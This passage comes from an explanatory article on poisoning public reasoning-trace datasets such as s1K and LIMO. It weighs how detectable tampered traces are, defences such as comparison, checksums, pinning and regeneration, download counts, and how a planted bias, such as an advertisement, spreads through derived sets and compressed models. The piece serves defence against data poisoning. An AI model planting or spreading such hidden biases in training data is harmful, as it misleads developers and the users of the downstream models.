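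The merged traces were easier to detect when the foreign reasoning was about VPNs, a subject unrelated to chemistry. An attacker who wants to influence an unrelated subject is therefore more likely to be discovered. Differences between chemistry and the other subjects may also have affected the scores, since a judge could find one subject's traces less consistent than another's for reasons unrelated to tampering.

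Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. A newer judge might well do better, especially at detecting factual errors, but nobody seems to have repeated the test. With a better judge, a set of a thousand traces would be a practical place to start screening, because it would take only a thousand calls to the model.

### Comparing, pinning and regenerating

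The most effective protection against an altered copy is to use the original. If a developer has the copy, a program can compare it with the original row by row and list ten changed traces within seconds, however well the new text blends in. This fails when there are no original traces to compare with, as with a new set or one with new traces for every question.

A checksum does the same job for a whole file. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents, and practically any change to the file changes the string. Builders can publish the checksum in their paper, where an intruder on the hosting site can't change it, and users can check that their download matches. But a match doesn't show that the file was sound when the builders calculated the checksum, so a set that already contained tampered traces from a poisoned teacher would pass.

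Repositories also keep earlier versions of a file, and a developer can pin one version so that later changes have no effect. Two of the rigged models that ThreatRoundup describes contained malware from the beginning, but the change that would activate it came only on 26 November. A user who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided that change but still had the inactive malware. Similarly, pinning s1K would protect a developer from traces altered later, but not from altered traces already in the pinned version.

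Regenerating the traces removes any tampering in them without anyone having to find it. Muennighoff and colleagues regenerated the s1K traces for other reasons, releasing s1K-1.1 seven days after the original. The model trained on the new traces scored 94.4% on MATH500, up from 92.6%, and 60.6% on GPQA, up from 56.6%. Developers with access to a strong teacher model may therefore want new traces even if they don't suspect tampering.

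The drawbacks of regenerating the traces are that the questions stay the same and the developer has to trust the new teacher. Cost also matters, since replacing 114,000 traces takes over a hundred times as many calls to the teacher as replacing a thousand. For s1K or LIMO, regeneration is probably the best choice for anyone seriously worried about tampering. It would defeat the purpose for someone who only wants to reproduce a published result, since that result depends on the original traces.

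### How many people would use a poisoned set

Chaudhari and colleagues say that public reasoning datasets are widely adopted, and that sets such as OpenThoughts-114k, OpenMathReasoning and Bespoke-Stratos-17k attract tens of thousands of downloads a month. In their own table, only OpenThoughts-114k clearly reaches that level.

| Dataset | Downloads per month | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | 76,000 | 65% |
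| OpenR1-Math-220k | 14,000 | 12% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 12,000 | 10% |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 7,000 | 6% |
| Medical-O1-SFT | 6,000 | 5% |
| s1K | 2,000 | 2% |

s1K has the fewest downloads of the six, about one for every 38 of OpenThoughts-114k. The table doesn't include LIMO. The counts are a snapshot from when the researchers wrote their paper, and interest in sets from early 2025 may have changed since.

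Downloads are also a poor measure of how many models people train. A script may download a set every time it runs, so a single research group can account for dozens of downloads, and some people download a set only to look at it. But a company may also download a set once and train many models on its own copy. Two thousand downloads a month shows that s1K was still in regular use, but the number of users could be anywhere from a few dozen to many hundreds.

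These figures are for the original, but the attacker Chaudhari and colleagues describe publishes an altered copy. On their owner's page, the copies with 944, 937 and 902 examples had 17, 33 and 27 downloads respectively, each less than 2% of s1K's monthly figure. An unknown user's version of an existing dataset evidently doesn't attract many people by itself. The fake OpenAI release attracted far more, probably because it imitated something new from a famous company.

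New small sets can attract attention quickly. In mid-June 2026, Hugging Face listed about 1.06 million datasets, and one called Fable-5-traces, with about 4,670 rows, was at the top of its trending list. Its name suggests it contained traces from one of Anthropic's Claude models. Its owner had updated it an hour earlier. It had 220 likes but only 41 downloads, so most people who liked it had probably not examined the data. An attacker could reach more people by quickly publishing traces from a popular new model than by altering a set that has been public for a year.

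### Derived sets and models

A set can have more influence than its downloads suggest, because people build other datasets and models from it. The builders of s1K also released s1-32B and s1.1, and other researchers have trained models on the set to study data selection, safety and poisoning. LIMO is reused in a similar way, mainly by people who study how little data a model needs. Most of the known models trained on either set come from research, and there is no good evidence that a widely used commercial product was trained on either.

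Hobbyists and small groups have used s1K too. In spring 2025, a user's page on Hugging Face listed a version of s1K for Google's Gemma models and a compressed 7-billion-weight Qwen model with 57 downloads. Both names suggest that the traces came from Claude. If so, tampering with Gemini's traces in the original would not have affected them, for the same reason that it would not affect s1K-1.1. Judging by its name, the dataset is also tokenised, which means its text has been converted into the numbers a model uses. People have to convert it back to read it, so they are less likely to inspect it casually.

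Derived sets that keep the original traces would inherit most of the tampering. If s1K-1.1 contained ten tampered traces, a random subset of 902 examples would include about nine of them. Merging the whole set into a collection of 100,000 would keep all ten, but their share would fall to about 0.01%. Whether the planted behaviour would survive that dilution depends on whether the number of tampered traces or their share of the data matters.

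Models trained on tampered traces can spread the effects to people who never see the dataset. cortexso's *simplescaling-s1* is a repackaged version of s1-32B, with compressed files as small as 12.3 gigabytes that run on cheaper hardware. Someone who downloads it may never have heard of s1K and has little reason to look at the training data. The bias could also survive further training, as Chaudhari and colleagues found with a planted advertisement.

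Corrections to a dataset spread less easily than copies of it. If s1K's builders found and replaced ten tampered traces, new downloads of the original would no longer contain them. Derived sets and compressed models would stay unchanged until their owners heard about the problem and fixed them, and owners who had moved on to newer models might never do so.
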